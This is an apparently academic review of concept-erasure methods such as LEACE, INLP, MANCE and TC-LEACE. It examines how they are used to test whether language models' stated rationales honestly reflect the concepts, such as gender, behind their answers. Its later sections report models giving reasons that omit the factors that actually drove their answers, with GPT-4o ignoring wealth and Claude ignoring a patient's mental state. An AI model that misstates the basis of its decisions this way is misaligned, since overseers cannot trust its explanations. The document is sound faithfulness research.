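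The protection fails when there are more than two labels. For example, if a classifier has four labels with weights (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), the label with the highest score shows which quadrant the point is in, and therefore its class. A language model's output layer is a classifier of this type with tens of thousands of labels, one for each token. *Log-linear Guardedness* points out that earlier work, including *Amnesic Probing*, had argued that a linear output layer could not recover an erased concept. That argument holds for the logits, but not for the choice of the most probable token.

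The researchers also tested this on BERT's vectors for biographies, after using RLACE to erase gender. Linear probes were then at most 2 points more accurate than always guessing the more common gender. Classifiers trained to tell two professions apart revealed little about gender. But when the researchers trained a classifier to reveal gender through its choice of label, between four and eight labels were enough to recover almost all the gender information. This shows that such labelling schemes exist, but not that a model trained to do something else would learn one.

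In a test of rationales, leakage can affect the answer and the explanation differently. A yes-or-no answer depends on the difference between two logits, while an explanation is a long series of choices among all the tokens. The explanation therefore has many more ways to reveal gender, even if the edit comes right before the output layer.

### Later layers can compute the concept again

Researchers usually edit hidden states earlier in the network, so attention and MLPs still process the result. These components can turn a nonlinear trace of the concept back into a linear one, as the two units do with the four points. They can also recover the concept from the surrounding text. If an edit erases the information that "keys" is a noun, BERT may recover it from the word "the".

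The experiments on part of speech mostly fit this explanation, though they don't prove it. Erasing part of speech with LEACE at a single layer of BERT did the most harm near the end of the network. This could be because BERT has more layers in which to recover the information after an early edit, or because it uses part of speech mainly in its later layers.

A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by erasing the concept at layer 4 and training new probes on the layers after it. If the probes can read part of speech again at layer 7, the model has restored it. Showing that the model uses the restored information would still require a second erasure at layer 7.

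Concept scrubbing removes any linear trace that reappears between layers, but a model can still use a nonlinear trace within a layer. Suppose an MLP uses such a trace to lower the scores of some women and raise those of others. If the two effects cancel on average, women and men still have the same mean after the MLP, so LEACE has nothing to remove at the next layer, even though gender has changed the scores of individual women.

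### Copies in the text and in the model's own words

Editing only the last token, as Nguyen and Tan did, leaves the hidden states for the candidate's name and pronouns unchanged, so attention can bring information about gender back to that token in the next layer.

The words the model writes are harder to control. When it writes "She has limited experience", the word "she" becomes part of the input for everything that follows, and its vector carries gender from the first layer on. A weak trace of gender can therefore become a clear one. Suppose erasure leaves just enough information for the model to use "she" for 60 percent of the women and 40 percent of the men. Once the pronoun is written, the model can get gender from it instead of from the weak trace. For the other 40 percent of women, the pronoun is wrong, and the rest of the explanation may follow it instead of the résumé.

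The result on classifiers with many labels also applies here, because the model's output layer chooses each word as a label. That word can reveal a concept that no linear probe could read from the word's hidden state. An edit at the last layer can therefore meet the linear guarantee at every position, yet the text can still reveal gender.

To block this route, researchers have to apply the edit at the generated tokens as well as at the résumé tokens. They could also make the model write "the candidate" instead of a pronoun, as long as they do the same in the unedited run. They can easily check for leakage by counting pronouns. If the edited model still writes "she" more often about women than about men, gender has leaked, even if probes don't detect it.

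Some leakage comes from the labels. EleutherAI's *diff in means* points out that a model may rely on a concept that correlates with the labelled one but isn't identical to it. Suppose the labels record each candidate's gender, but the model responds to how stereotypically feminine a résumé seems. Erasing gender gives women and men the same average representation, but it can leave the difference between a man who bakes pastries and a man who builds computers, which the model can still use.

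### What a probe can recover and what the model uses

A probe can recover information that the model never uses, and this kind of leakage doesn't invalidate the test. *LEACE* argues similarly that nonlinear erasure may be unnecessary, because researchers have had success describing networks as encoding features in linear subspaces. A model can't use a concept that no sufficiently powerful predictor can find, and how powerful the predictor must be depends on the model.

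This argument has some merit. Avitan and colleagues trained their probe on thousands of labelled hidden states solely to find the concept, whereas a language model's later layers have fixed weights. If nothing in those layers combines x₁ and x₂, the model can't distinguish class A from class B, even if a probe can do so easily.

But the model's later layers may already be able to recover gender after erasure, without retraining. They learned their weights by predicting enormous amounts of text, and gender often helps to predict the next word. They also contain far more nonlinear units than the probe, which had 128. So a nonlinear probe's success after erasure doesn't prove that the test has failed, and the model may still recover gender when the probe can't.

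Matched résumés offer a more direct check. If a man's and a woman's version differ only in the name and pronouns, any consistent difference between the model's answers after the edit must come from information the edit did not remove. Karvonen and Marks's edit nearly closed the average gaps, which suggests that the models made little net use of leaked information about race and gender. The small gaps that remained may come from leakage or noise.

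Opposite effects can cancel out in an average gap, so researchers should also count the pairs that still get different answers. Comparing the two versions in each pair still can't detect leakage of information that both share. If both mention a women's robotics club, the model can still infer gender from the club without answering them differently.

Another option is to repeat the test with a more thorough eraser. If LEACE narrows a gap from 10 points to 4 and a nonlinear eraser narrows it to 1, the model may have been using the nonlinear trace that LEACE left behind. The nonlinear eraser may also have done more damage, so this test needs control directions too. If both erasers leave the gap at 4, nonlinear leakage at that position probably isn't why it remains.

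### How leakage changes the verdict on a rationale

If an answer relied on gender but erasure leaves some gender information behind, the answer may barely change. A rationale that cited gender would then appear wrong although it was accurate, and one that didn't mention gender would appear accurate although it left out something the answer relied on.

Suppose a model gives 300 answers, and 100 of its rationales cite gender. Of these rationales, 80 are accurate and 20 are false. The model also relied on gender in 50 of the 200 answers whose rationales don't cite it. Because of leakage, the erasure test detects only 60 percent of the cases in which the model relied on gender.

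| | True number | Number found by the test |
|---|---|---|
| False citations, out of 100 | 20 | 52 |
| Omissions, out of 200 | 50 | 30 |

The test detects reliance on the concept in only 48 of the 80 cases where the model accurately cited it, so it wrongly classes the other 32 citations as false. It also misses 20 of the 50 cases where the model relied on the concept without citing it. The test therefore overstates how often the model cites a concept it didn't use and understates how often it leaves out one it did.

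In NeuroFaith, Bhan and colleagues edited only the last token of each text, so the model could still use the words that expressed the concept at earlier positions. Some of the citations that appeared false in their results may therefore be accurate, because those words could have kept the model's answer the same after the edit.

Leakage can distort results for the explanation too. Suppose that erasing gender from both passes cuts the gap in interview rates from 10 points to 1 but leaves the mention rate at 40 percent. The explanations could still depend on the information behind the answers, because the edit may have worked in the answer pass but failed in the explanation pass. The model may have written a pronoun in the first sentence of its explanation and read gender from it afterwards.

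A change that appears despite leakage is still evidence of reliance, provided that control directions don't produce it. The change usually underestimates the concept's total effect, but it can overestimate it when the concept influences an answer in two opposite ways. Suppose gender lowers the probability of an interview by 10 percentage points through one route and raises it by 8 through another, for a total effect of −2 points. An edit that blocks only the first route would change the probability by 10 points instead of 2.

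Researchers could estimate how much a test misses by planting an influence of known size. For example, they could instruct the model to favour women and count how many of the resulting changes disappear when they erase gender. If 60 percent disappear, finding 48 accurate citations suggests a true number of about 48 ÷ 0.6, or 80. This correction assumes that erasure misses the planted influence as often as the natural one, which may be wrong. An explicit instruction could make the model read gender directly from the name, while a learned bias might draw on the whole résumé.

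### What nonlinear erasers achieve

The first attempts at nonlinear erasure extended the linear methods by using a kernel, which maps each hidden state to a larger set of features that can include products such as x₁x₂, and then erasing the concept linearly from those features. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains that this protects only against predictors that are linear in the chosen features. In the four-point example, the features might be (x₁, x₂, x₁x₂). Linear erasure sets the third to zero, but a nonlinear predictor can recover it by multiplying the first two.

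The Obliviator method trains a network to transform the hidden states in several rounds. It measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which adds up how strongly smooth functions of the transformed state correlate with functions of the concept. With a suitable choice of functions, HSIC is zero only if the transformed state and the concept are statistically independent. Training lowers this dependence while preserving the transformed state's dependence on the original hidden state and on any task labels.

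Avitan and colleagues note a practical obstacle to using Obliviator in a causal test. Its output may have a different number of dimensions from the original hidden state, in which case one can't put it back into the model. Their method, MANCE, keeps the dimensions the same and tries to keep each edited state close to natural ones:

1. Train a small neural network to predict the concept from the hidden states.
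2. For each hidden state, find the direction in which the network's prediction changes fastest.
3. Keep only the part of that direction along which nearby unedited hidden states vary. Then reduce the hidden state's component along it, moving by at most a tenth of the average distance to those neighbours.
4. Repeat for 60 rounds, training a new network every eight rounds.

A version called MANCE++ first applies LEACE and then removes the two directions along which the classes differ most in their variance.

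Avitan and colleagues tested MANCE in 119 settings, 80 of which used images of faces. The other 39 paired each of 13 language models with three concepts, which were gender, sycophancy and whether a response is safe. In each setting, they measured how much the edit harmed a second concept, such as profession when they erased gender. For three limits on that harm, the table shows how many points higher a new nonlinear probe scored than always guessing the more common label would. The brackets give the number of settings in which the probe fell to chance, out of those where the method stayed within the limit.

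| Method | At most 1 point of harm | At most 3 points | At most 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (5 of 38) | 18.6 (5 of 39) | 18.6 (5 of 39) |
| INLP | 14.1 (7 of 38) | 13.8 (7 of 39) | 13.6 (8 of 39) |
| MANCE++ without the restriction to natural directions | 5.7 (7 of 20) | 9.8 (11 of 30) | 9.8 (12 of 33) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (19 of 33) | 0.0 (32 of 37) | 0.0 (35 of 39) |

MANCE++ removes nearly everything this probe can find, and restricting the edits to natural directions helps considerably. For gender, MANCE++ reduced the probe to chance accuracy in only 3 of the 13 models under the strictest limit, but in 12 of 13 when profession accuracy could fall by up to 5 points.

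The zeros probably understate somewhat how much of the concept remains. Avitan and colleagues appear to have picked the best round for each setting using the same test data they report results on. A method with 60 rounds has many more opportunities to score near chance than LEACE, which has only one. Averaging also lets probe accuracy slightly below chance in one setting offset a leak in another.

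MANCE++ is also much slower than LEACE, taking about eight minutes on one gender dataset compared with under four seconds. MANCE++ has to search for neighbours for each new hidden state, while LEACE applies one fixed formula, so using MANCE++ to edit every token of a long explanation at many layers would take far more computation.

Researchers have also used language-model agents to design new erasers. Some of these were better than LEACE at preventing nonlinear probes from recovering the concept and did no more damage to other information, but this result is also limited to what probes can recover.

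### Whether perfect erasure is possible

In the four-point example, setting x₂ to zero moves one point from each class to (1, 0) and the other to (−1, 0). The classes then have identical distributions, so no predictor can tell them apart. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* looks for projections like this one that make the classes' whole distributions match, whereas LEACE matches only their means. The paper warns that more flexible, nonlinear edits may harm unrelated information.

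*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) calculates how much information can survive. It assumes that there are finitely many possible hidden states, more of them than there are classes, and that no two classes share one. Perfect erasure is then possible, and the edited state Z can retain at most

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

where X is the original hidden state and A is the concept. The left side is the information that Z retains about X, and the right side is the uncertainty about X that remains once we know the concept. Four equally likely points carry two bits of information, and the class accounts for one of them, so an eraser can keep at most one bit. Setting x₂ to zero keeps exactly one, the value of x₁.

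This limit concerns only the amount of information retained, regardless of whether the rest of the model can use it. An eraser could merge the hidden state for a female accountant with that for a male plumber, and do the same for every other pair. It might retain as much information as the limit allows, but the later layers could probably use little of it. In a causal test, a perfectly erased state is useful only if the model can still process it normally.

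In *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They state a theorem that perfect nonlinear erasure always changes the hidden states more than replacing them all with their mean. The four points are a counterexample, because replacing each with the mean, (0, 0), causes an average squared change of 2, while setting x₂ to zero also removes the concept completely and causes a change of only 1. Perfect erasure may be very hard in a real model, but their theorem doesn't show that it's impossible.

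### Which erasers have faced generated text

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, from October 2026, comes closest to combining strong erasure with generated text. It trains an encoder that turns a hidden state h into a code z, and a decoder that reconstructs h from z and the concept label c. The training penalises reconstruction errors and any dependence between z and c. If the concept is gender, and z is independent of it but the decoder can still rebuild h perfectly, then z must contain everything in h except gender. The proof of this assumes that gender is independent of everything else in the hidden state, which isn't true of biographies in which most of the nurses are women. Training also isn't guaranteed to achieve independence or perfect reconstruction.

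The method lowered a gender probe's accuracy on BERT's vectors for biographies to about 56 percent, which is roughly chance. A classifier could still predict profession from the edited vectors with about 74 percent accuracy. At the same level of gender leakage, profession accuracy with Obliviator was about 56 percent, or 61 percent when it was trained with profession labels.

These erasure tests used probes, as did MANCE's. *Fundamental Limits* used vectors from GPT-4, a closed model, so outsiders can't insert edited states into it. The generated text in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* comes from its steering experiments. In one, the researchers shifted the last-layer hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B from "toxic" to "non-toxic" while it continued a set of prompts. The average toxicity score fell from 0.163 to 0.074, and the text became slightly less fluent and slightly less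 on topic.

The same decoder could in principle erase gender during a test of rationales. One would encode every candidate's hidden state and decode it with the same label, say "woman", for everybody. The result would have the right number of dimensions, and it would contain no information about the candidate's gender if z didn't. But in the toxicity experiment, replacing whole hidden states at every token could let reconstruction errors build up. The researchers instead kept the original state and added the difference between two decoded versions:

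h + β (d(z, c′) − d(z, c))

Here d is the decoder, c′ is the new label and β is the strength of the edit. If this formula were used for erasure, any trace of gender that the decoder fails to reproduce would remain, because the original h stays in the sum. The formula also requires the candidate's true label c at every step, which LEACE does not.

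## What if the edit removes more than the concept?

An edit can also remove information that merely correlates with the concept. The answer may then change even though the model never used the concept, making an accurate rationale that doesn't mention the concept look incomplete.

Suppose a model screens applicants for a nursing job, and half of the applicants are women. Among the women, 80 percent have worked as nurses and 20 percent as engineers. Among the men, 20 percent have worked as nurses and 80 percent as engineers. Each hidden state consists of two numbers, one for gender (1 for women, −1 for men) and one for occupation (1 for nurses, −1 for engineers). The later layers use only the occupation number and answer "yes" if it is above 0.5, so the model selects every nurse and no engineers for interview. Its explanations cite nursing experience, which is the correct and complete reason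 for its decisions.

A researcher fits LEACE on these applicants to erase gender. Women average (1, 0.6) and men (−1, −0.6), so their averages differ in occupation as well as gender. LEACE turns (x₁, x₂) into (0, x₂ − 0.6x₁). For a female nurse, the occupation number falls from 1 to 0.4, which changes the model's answer to "no". Female nurses make up 40 percent of the applicants, so erasing gender changes 40 percent of the answers. The model seems to rely heavily on gender and never include it in its stated reasons, although it didn't use gender at all.

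The usual controls might not reveal the mistake. In a real model with thousands of dimensions, a random direction carries very little information about occupation, so removing it would change few answers. Scores on a test of general knowledge, like the one in the hiring study, could also stay the same. Restoring the gender label, as in amnesic probing, would seem to confirm the result, because a retrained output layer could add 0.6x₁ back and recover occupation exactly.

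Comparing matched résumés before the edit reveals the mistake, because a man and a woman with the same occupation already get the same answer. The researcher can also prevent the mistake by fitting LEACE on pairs of résumés that differ only in name and pronouns. The women and men then have the same occupations, so the edit leaves occupation alone. But this only works if the researcher can change the concept in the text without changing anything else.

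### Why probes use correlated features

INLP can remove occupation along with gender even when a probe could predict gender perfectly without using occupation. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves this for probes that maximise the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example.

An example with four hidden states shows why. A female nurse is at (1, 1), a female engineer at (3, −1), a male engineer at (−1, −1) and a male nurse at (−3, 1). A probe that uses only the first number separates the women from the men with a margin of 1. A probe that weights both numbers equally also classifies everyone correctly, with a larger margin of about 1.41. Training therefore favours the second probe, which also uses occupation, encoded in the second number.

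When INLP deletes that probe's direction, the female nurse and the male engineer both move to (0, 0), so no later layer can distinguish their occupations.

Kumar and colleagues assume that the concept and the task information are held in separate dimensions, and that the concept dimensions alone can classify every example. Both assumptions make probing easier than it would be in practice. They also assume that the task information predicts the concept for the examples nearest the boundary, which is more likely when the concept and the task correlate.

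In Kumar and colleagues' experiments on four datasets, INLP removed more task information as the correlation between the concept and the task label grew, until the main classifier did no better than chance. They also applied INLP to classifiers that did not use the concept. It made these less accurate or caused them to start using the concept, however strong the correlation was. They conclude that amnesic probing can make this damage look like reliance on the concept.

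Their proof doesn't cover LEACE, which uses a least-squares probe. In the nursing example, that probe puts no weight on occupation. LEACE still damages the occupation information because it subtracts a multiple of the difference between the women's and men's mean representations, which differ in occupation.

Erasing a concept more completely can also remove more information about other things. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* gives an example in which a language model uses "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. The choice of verb then fully reveals grammatical number, so an edit can't remove all the information about number without also removing the choice of verb.

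*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* therefore also tests whether an edit removes only the concept, using two criteria. Stability means that the edited hidden state keeps its other information, and containment means that the removed part holds only information about the concept. LEACE did fairly well for grammatical number in English. The single direction it found held much of the information about number, and removing that direction left most other information intact.

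### Edits that protect the task

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second condition to LEACE. Their method, SPLINCE, must satisfy

P Σ_XZ = 0 and P Σ_XY = Σ_XY

where Z is the concept to erase and Y is a label for information to keep, such as occupation. The first condition is linear guardedness. The second keeps every coordinate's covariance with occupation exactly as it was. Among all the edits that meet both conditions, SPLINCE makes the smallest average squared change.

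*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses task-conditional LEACE, or TC-LEACE. This method removes the difference between women and men within each occupation, instead of making the average for all women equal the average for all men.

The table shows what happens to the occupation number in the nursing example. The model still answers "yes" above 0.5.

| Applicant | Share of applicants | No edit | LEACE | SPLINCE | TC-LEACE |
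|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 40% | 1 | 0.4 | 0.625 | 1 |
| Male nurse | 10% | 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Female engineer | 10% | −1 | −1.6 | −2.5 | −1 |
| Male engineer | 40% | −1 | −0.4 | −0.625 | −1 |

SPLINCE keeps the nurses' average at 1 and the engineers' at −1, and in this example every answer stays the same. With a cut-off of 0.7, however, the female nurses would still get a "no", because SPLINCE preserves the average for each occupation but not the individual values.

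LEACE and SPLINCE both make women and men differ within each occupation, although the number used by the model was the same for both before the edit. He and colleagues call such differences conditional leakage, and they prove that a linear edit must accept some leakage of this kind or give up the task information. If women and men in each occupation have the same mean, m_N for nurses and m_E for engineers, then the overall means differ by

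(0.8 m_N + 0.2 m_E) − (0.2 m_N + 0.8 m_E) = 0.6 (m_N − m_E)

Ordinary guardedness requires this difference to be zero, which is possible only if nurses and engineers also have the same mean. The edit would then have removed all linear information about occupation.

After TC-LEACE, a new probe could still predict gender with 80 percent accuracy from occupation alone. TC-LEACE is the right edit for testing a rationale that cites nursing experience, because the question is whether the model used gender in addition to occupation. A researcher who ran only the usual leakage check would wrongly conclude that the edit had failed.

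He and colleagues tested these ideas on images, so the results may not carry over to language models. In face photographs, they erased one attribute and treated another as the task, using 85 pairs of attributes and four models. Conditional leakage remained after LEACE in every model. In chest X-rays, they erased whether the patient had a chest tube, which is strongly associated with a diagnosis of collapsed lung. TC-LEACE recovered most of the diagnostic information that LEACE had lost, and leaked about as much as LEACE within each diagnosis.

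Both methods depend on someone choosing and labelling what to protect. Fitting TC-LEACE requires examples labelled for both gender and occupation, including every combination of the two. SPLINCE assumes the useful information lies in directions that covary with the task label, and that these directions don't overlap with the concept's after whitening. Neither method specifically protects a correlate that nobody has labelled, such as a career break.

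The model's own decision would be a bad choice of label. If gender had influenced the decisions, SPLINCE would preserve the hidden states' covariance with those biased decisions, and TC-LEACE would remove gender differences only among applicants who got the same decision. Either edit could leave intact the effect the researcher wants to measure.

### Measuring the damage

Researchers often check an edit by training a new classifier for another property, such as profession, but this can miss damage that affects the language model's decisions. After LEACE in the nursing example, the occupation number is still positive for every nurse and negative for every engineer, so a new classifier could separate them perfectly. But the original model still rejects the female nurses, because its cut-off hasn't moved.

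LEACE, mean projection and SPLINCE all delete the same direction for a concept with two values. Holstege and colleagues prove that a linear classifier retrained after the edit, without any penalty on large weights, therefore makes the same predictions whichever edit was used. The choice matters for a language model because its later layers aren't retrained.

Pont and Garth measure interference between two concepts as

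1 − (score for occupation after erasing gender) / (score for occupation before)

where the score is how much a probe improves on the best constant guess. With squared error as the loss, interference in the nursing example is 0.36, so this measure detects damage that classification accuracy misses. Pont and Garth also found that separating the concepts before erasing one raised accuracy for the worst-performing group by an average of 21.89 points, with similar leakage. For a test of a language model, though, the later layers would have to cope with hidden states that someone had rearranged.

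In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) tested selectivity more directly. He used LEACE to erase sentiment, negation and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) at each layer of BERT. He then measured how much closer together the edit moved pairs of texts that differ in the concept. As a control, he removed random directions matched for energy, so the edits were about equally large.

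| Concept | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 3.2% | 3.0% | 6.8% | 9.9% |
| Sentiment | 2.6% | 3.2% | 7.2% | 6.8% |
| Entailment | 0.1% | 1.7% | 3.9% | 3.1% |

Removing random directions never shrank the distances by more than 0.1 percent at these layers, and often increased them slightly. This is good evidence that the edits affected the intended concepts, but weaker evidence that BERT used those concepts, because removing the direction that separates two groups should bring the groups closer together whether or not later layers use that direction.

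Billa also used five tasks to test whether the edits were specific, and the edits passed 8 of 11 checks. One failure came from a task on which BERT was already 96.3 percent accurate, which left little room to detect an effect. In another, erasing negation should have made BERT worse at judging pairs of sentences, but it made BERT better on average across the deeper layers. At layer 6, it lowered accuracy from 59 to 45.7 percent. The third failed check required the edited vectors to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with the originals. Billa reports that entailment failed this check at three layers, but of the three values he gives (0.941, 0.953 and 0.964), only the first is below the limit.

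These failures are not serious, but they show how much the task and the layer can affect whether an edit seems selective. Billa treats the erasure results only as supporting evidence in a study of another subject.

### Comparing estimates with edited texts

If someone can change a concept in the text, they can check an erasure estimate against the resulting change in the model's answer. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues did this with restaurant reviews in CEBaB, a dataset they published in 2022. People rewrote each review to change one of four concepts, such as the quality of the service. The researchers then compared the change in a model's sentiment prediction with the effect estimated by each explanation method, including INLP.

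*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) reports that many popular methods estimated the effects poorly and often did no better than a simple baseline that compares existing texts with different values of the concept.

Toker and colleagues also point out that CEBaB's references are approximate, because a person who changes what a review says about the service may change other things too. Their benchmark, LIBERTy, generates texts from an explicit causal model. For a CV, the causal model first sets the values of concepts such as race and education, taking into account how they affect one another. A language model then writes the CV from those values, a template and a description of the writer. To create a comparison, the researchers change one concept, update everything that depends on it, and have the language model write the text again with all else fixed.

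LIBERTy has datasets for CV screening, disease detection and workplace violence prediction. It scores explanation methods by how far their estimates are from the reference effects, and by whether they rank the effects correctly. If changing experience shifts a prediction by 0.3 and changing gender shifts it by 0.1, a method that estimates 6 and 2 ranks them correctly, even though its numbers are on a different scale.

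Across five models, the best methods overall were matching methods, which estimate a concept's effect by finding a similar existing text with a different value for that concept. Toker and colleagues also tested linear erasure, so neither benchmark gives much reason to prefer erasure for estimating the size of an effect.

A researcher making this comparison must also decide whether to count indirect effects. In LIBERTy, changing one concept can change others that depend on it, and the reference effect includes those changes. If gender influences occupation in the causal model, an effect that passes through occupation counts as an effect of gender. This would be misleading in a test of whether "nursing experience" is an honest reason.

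### Concepts with no "absent" value

Toker and colleagues use LEACE only for disease detection, because they interpret erasure as setting a concept to 0, and 0 has to mean that the concept is absent. This makes sense for a symptom like fever, which a patient may not have. It doesn't make sense for gender, because neither "man" nor "woman" means that gender is absent. Erasing gender from the hidden state for a woman's résumé doesn't produce the hidden state for a man's, and it may produce one that no real résumé would.

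Suppose the model gives "no" a probability of 0.80 for a woman and 0.60 for an otherwise identical man, and erasing gender from the hidden state changes both to 0.78. Erasure then lowers the probability by 2 percentage points for the woman and raises it by 18 for the man. Changing the woman's gender lowers it by 20 points, so an erasure estimate based only on women would miss most of the difference.

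The objection is weaker for résumés than for many other texts, because a résumé can leave out every clue to gender. But LEACE only makes the average hidden states for women and men equal. It isn't designed to recreate the hidden state that a résumé without those clues would produce.

Researchers can avoid the problem by swapping one value for another. Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, split each vector into two parts. The part x∥ lies along the directions that covary with the concept, and x⊥ is the rest. To change the concept to the value z, they keep x⊥ and replace x∥ with

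W(z) x⊥ + b(z)

The method fits W(z) and b(z) by linear regression on texts that have the value z. For a woman's résumé, it can then predict the x∥ of a man's résumé with the same x⊥. It also works for concepts with several values, so it can show which group a model treats differently.

Some evidence suggests that such swaps give better estimates. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* reports that, on CEBaB, intervening on the concept's component made both INLP's and LEACE's estimates of causal effects more accurate. More recent methods, including *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* and *MUtE* (2026), can both erase a concept and change its value.

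However, swapping values doesn't solve the problem of correlated concepts. Lemberger and Saillenfest assume that changing the concept leaves x⊥ unaffected. In the nursing example, x⊥ depends on x₂ − 0.6x₁, which mixes occupation with gender. Changing a female nurse into a man while keeping x⊥ fixed moves the point from (1, 1) to (−1, −0.2), although a male nurse should be at (−1, 1). The model would answer "no" and again appear to use gender. If women and men had the same occupations in the fitting data, the method would find the right point.

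### Editing the question instead

Matton and colleagues avoid the model's internals and edit the text. Their method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question to change or remove one concept at a time.
2. The model under test answers each version 50 times and gives its reasons.
3. The effect of a concept is the average KL divergence between the answers to the edited question and to the original.
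4. GPT-4o judges how often the reasons, across all versions of the question, present the concept as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these rates and the effects.

Fifty answers give only a rough estimate for each question, so the scores come from a statistical model that shares information between questions. The table shows the scores, with 90 percent credible intervals in brackets. BBQ tests for social bias, and MedQA contains medical exam questions.

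| Model | BBQ | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

GPT-3.5 scored highest even though it was the oldest of the three models, but with 30 questions per dataset, the intervals overlap too much to rank the models with confidence. All three date from 2024 or earlier.

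One BBQ question asks which of two men helping with a bake sale is incompetent. The poor man asks for help with measurements, while the rich man checks the oven. GPT-4o nearly always answered that this couldn't be determined. In explaining its answers, it always cited what the men were doing, which had an effect of only 0.03, and never mentioned their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64.

When Matton and colleagues removed any mention of the men's wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who asked for help. Mentioning wealth therefore seems to have made the models more cautious, perhaps because of safety training. When the researchers instead swapped the men's wealth, both models became more likely to choose the man asking for help, who was now rich. A test that only swaps values could miss a model's reaction to the mention of a concept, so removing the concept can be informative even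 if it has no natural "absent" value.

On a medical question about a patient who had collapsed, Claude always cited her vital signs (effect 0.07) in its reasons and never cited her mental state, which had the largest effect (0.32).

Matton and colleagues assume that one concept can change without affecting the others, and they acknowledge that their method, too, sometimes fails when concepts correlate. If GPT-4o leaves a clue to gender in the text, such as a women's robotics club, the estimated effect of gender will be too small. Erasure tends to make the estimate too large when it also removes correlated concepts.

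Text edits work on closed models, keep the input close to something a person might write, and show directly what would change the answer. But they can't show where the model used a concept. They also don't suit the explanation-only run, because changing the candidate's gender there would leave the model explaining a decision about a different résumé. Erasure avoids this problem, but it requires access to the model's activations, and the direction it removes may contain more than gender.

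Using both methods on the same résumés can help locate an error. If swapping names and pronouns changes 2 percent of the answers and erasing gender changes 12 percent, the model may be inferring gender from other parts of the résumé, or the eraser may have also removed information about occupation. A researcher could then repeat the erasure with TC-LEACE, using occupation as the task label. If erasure now changes only about 2 percent of the answers, the lost information about occupation probably explains most of the difference.
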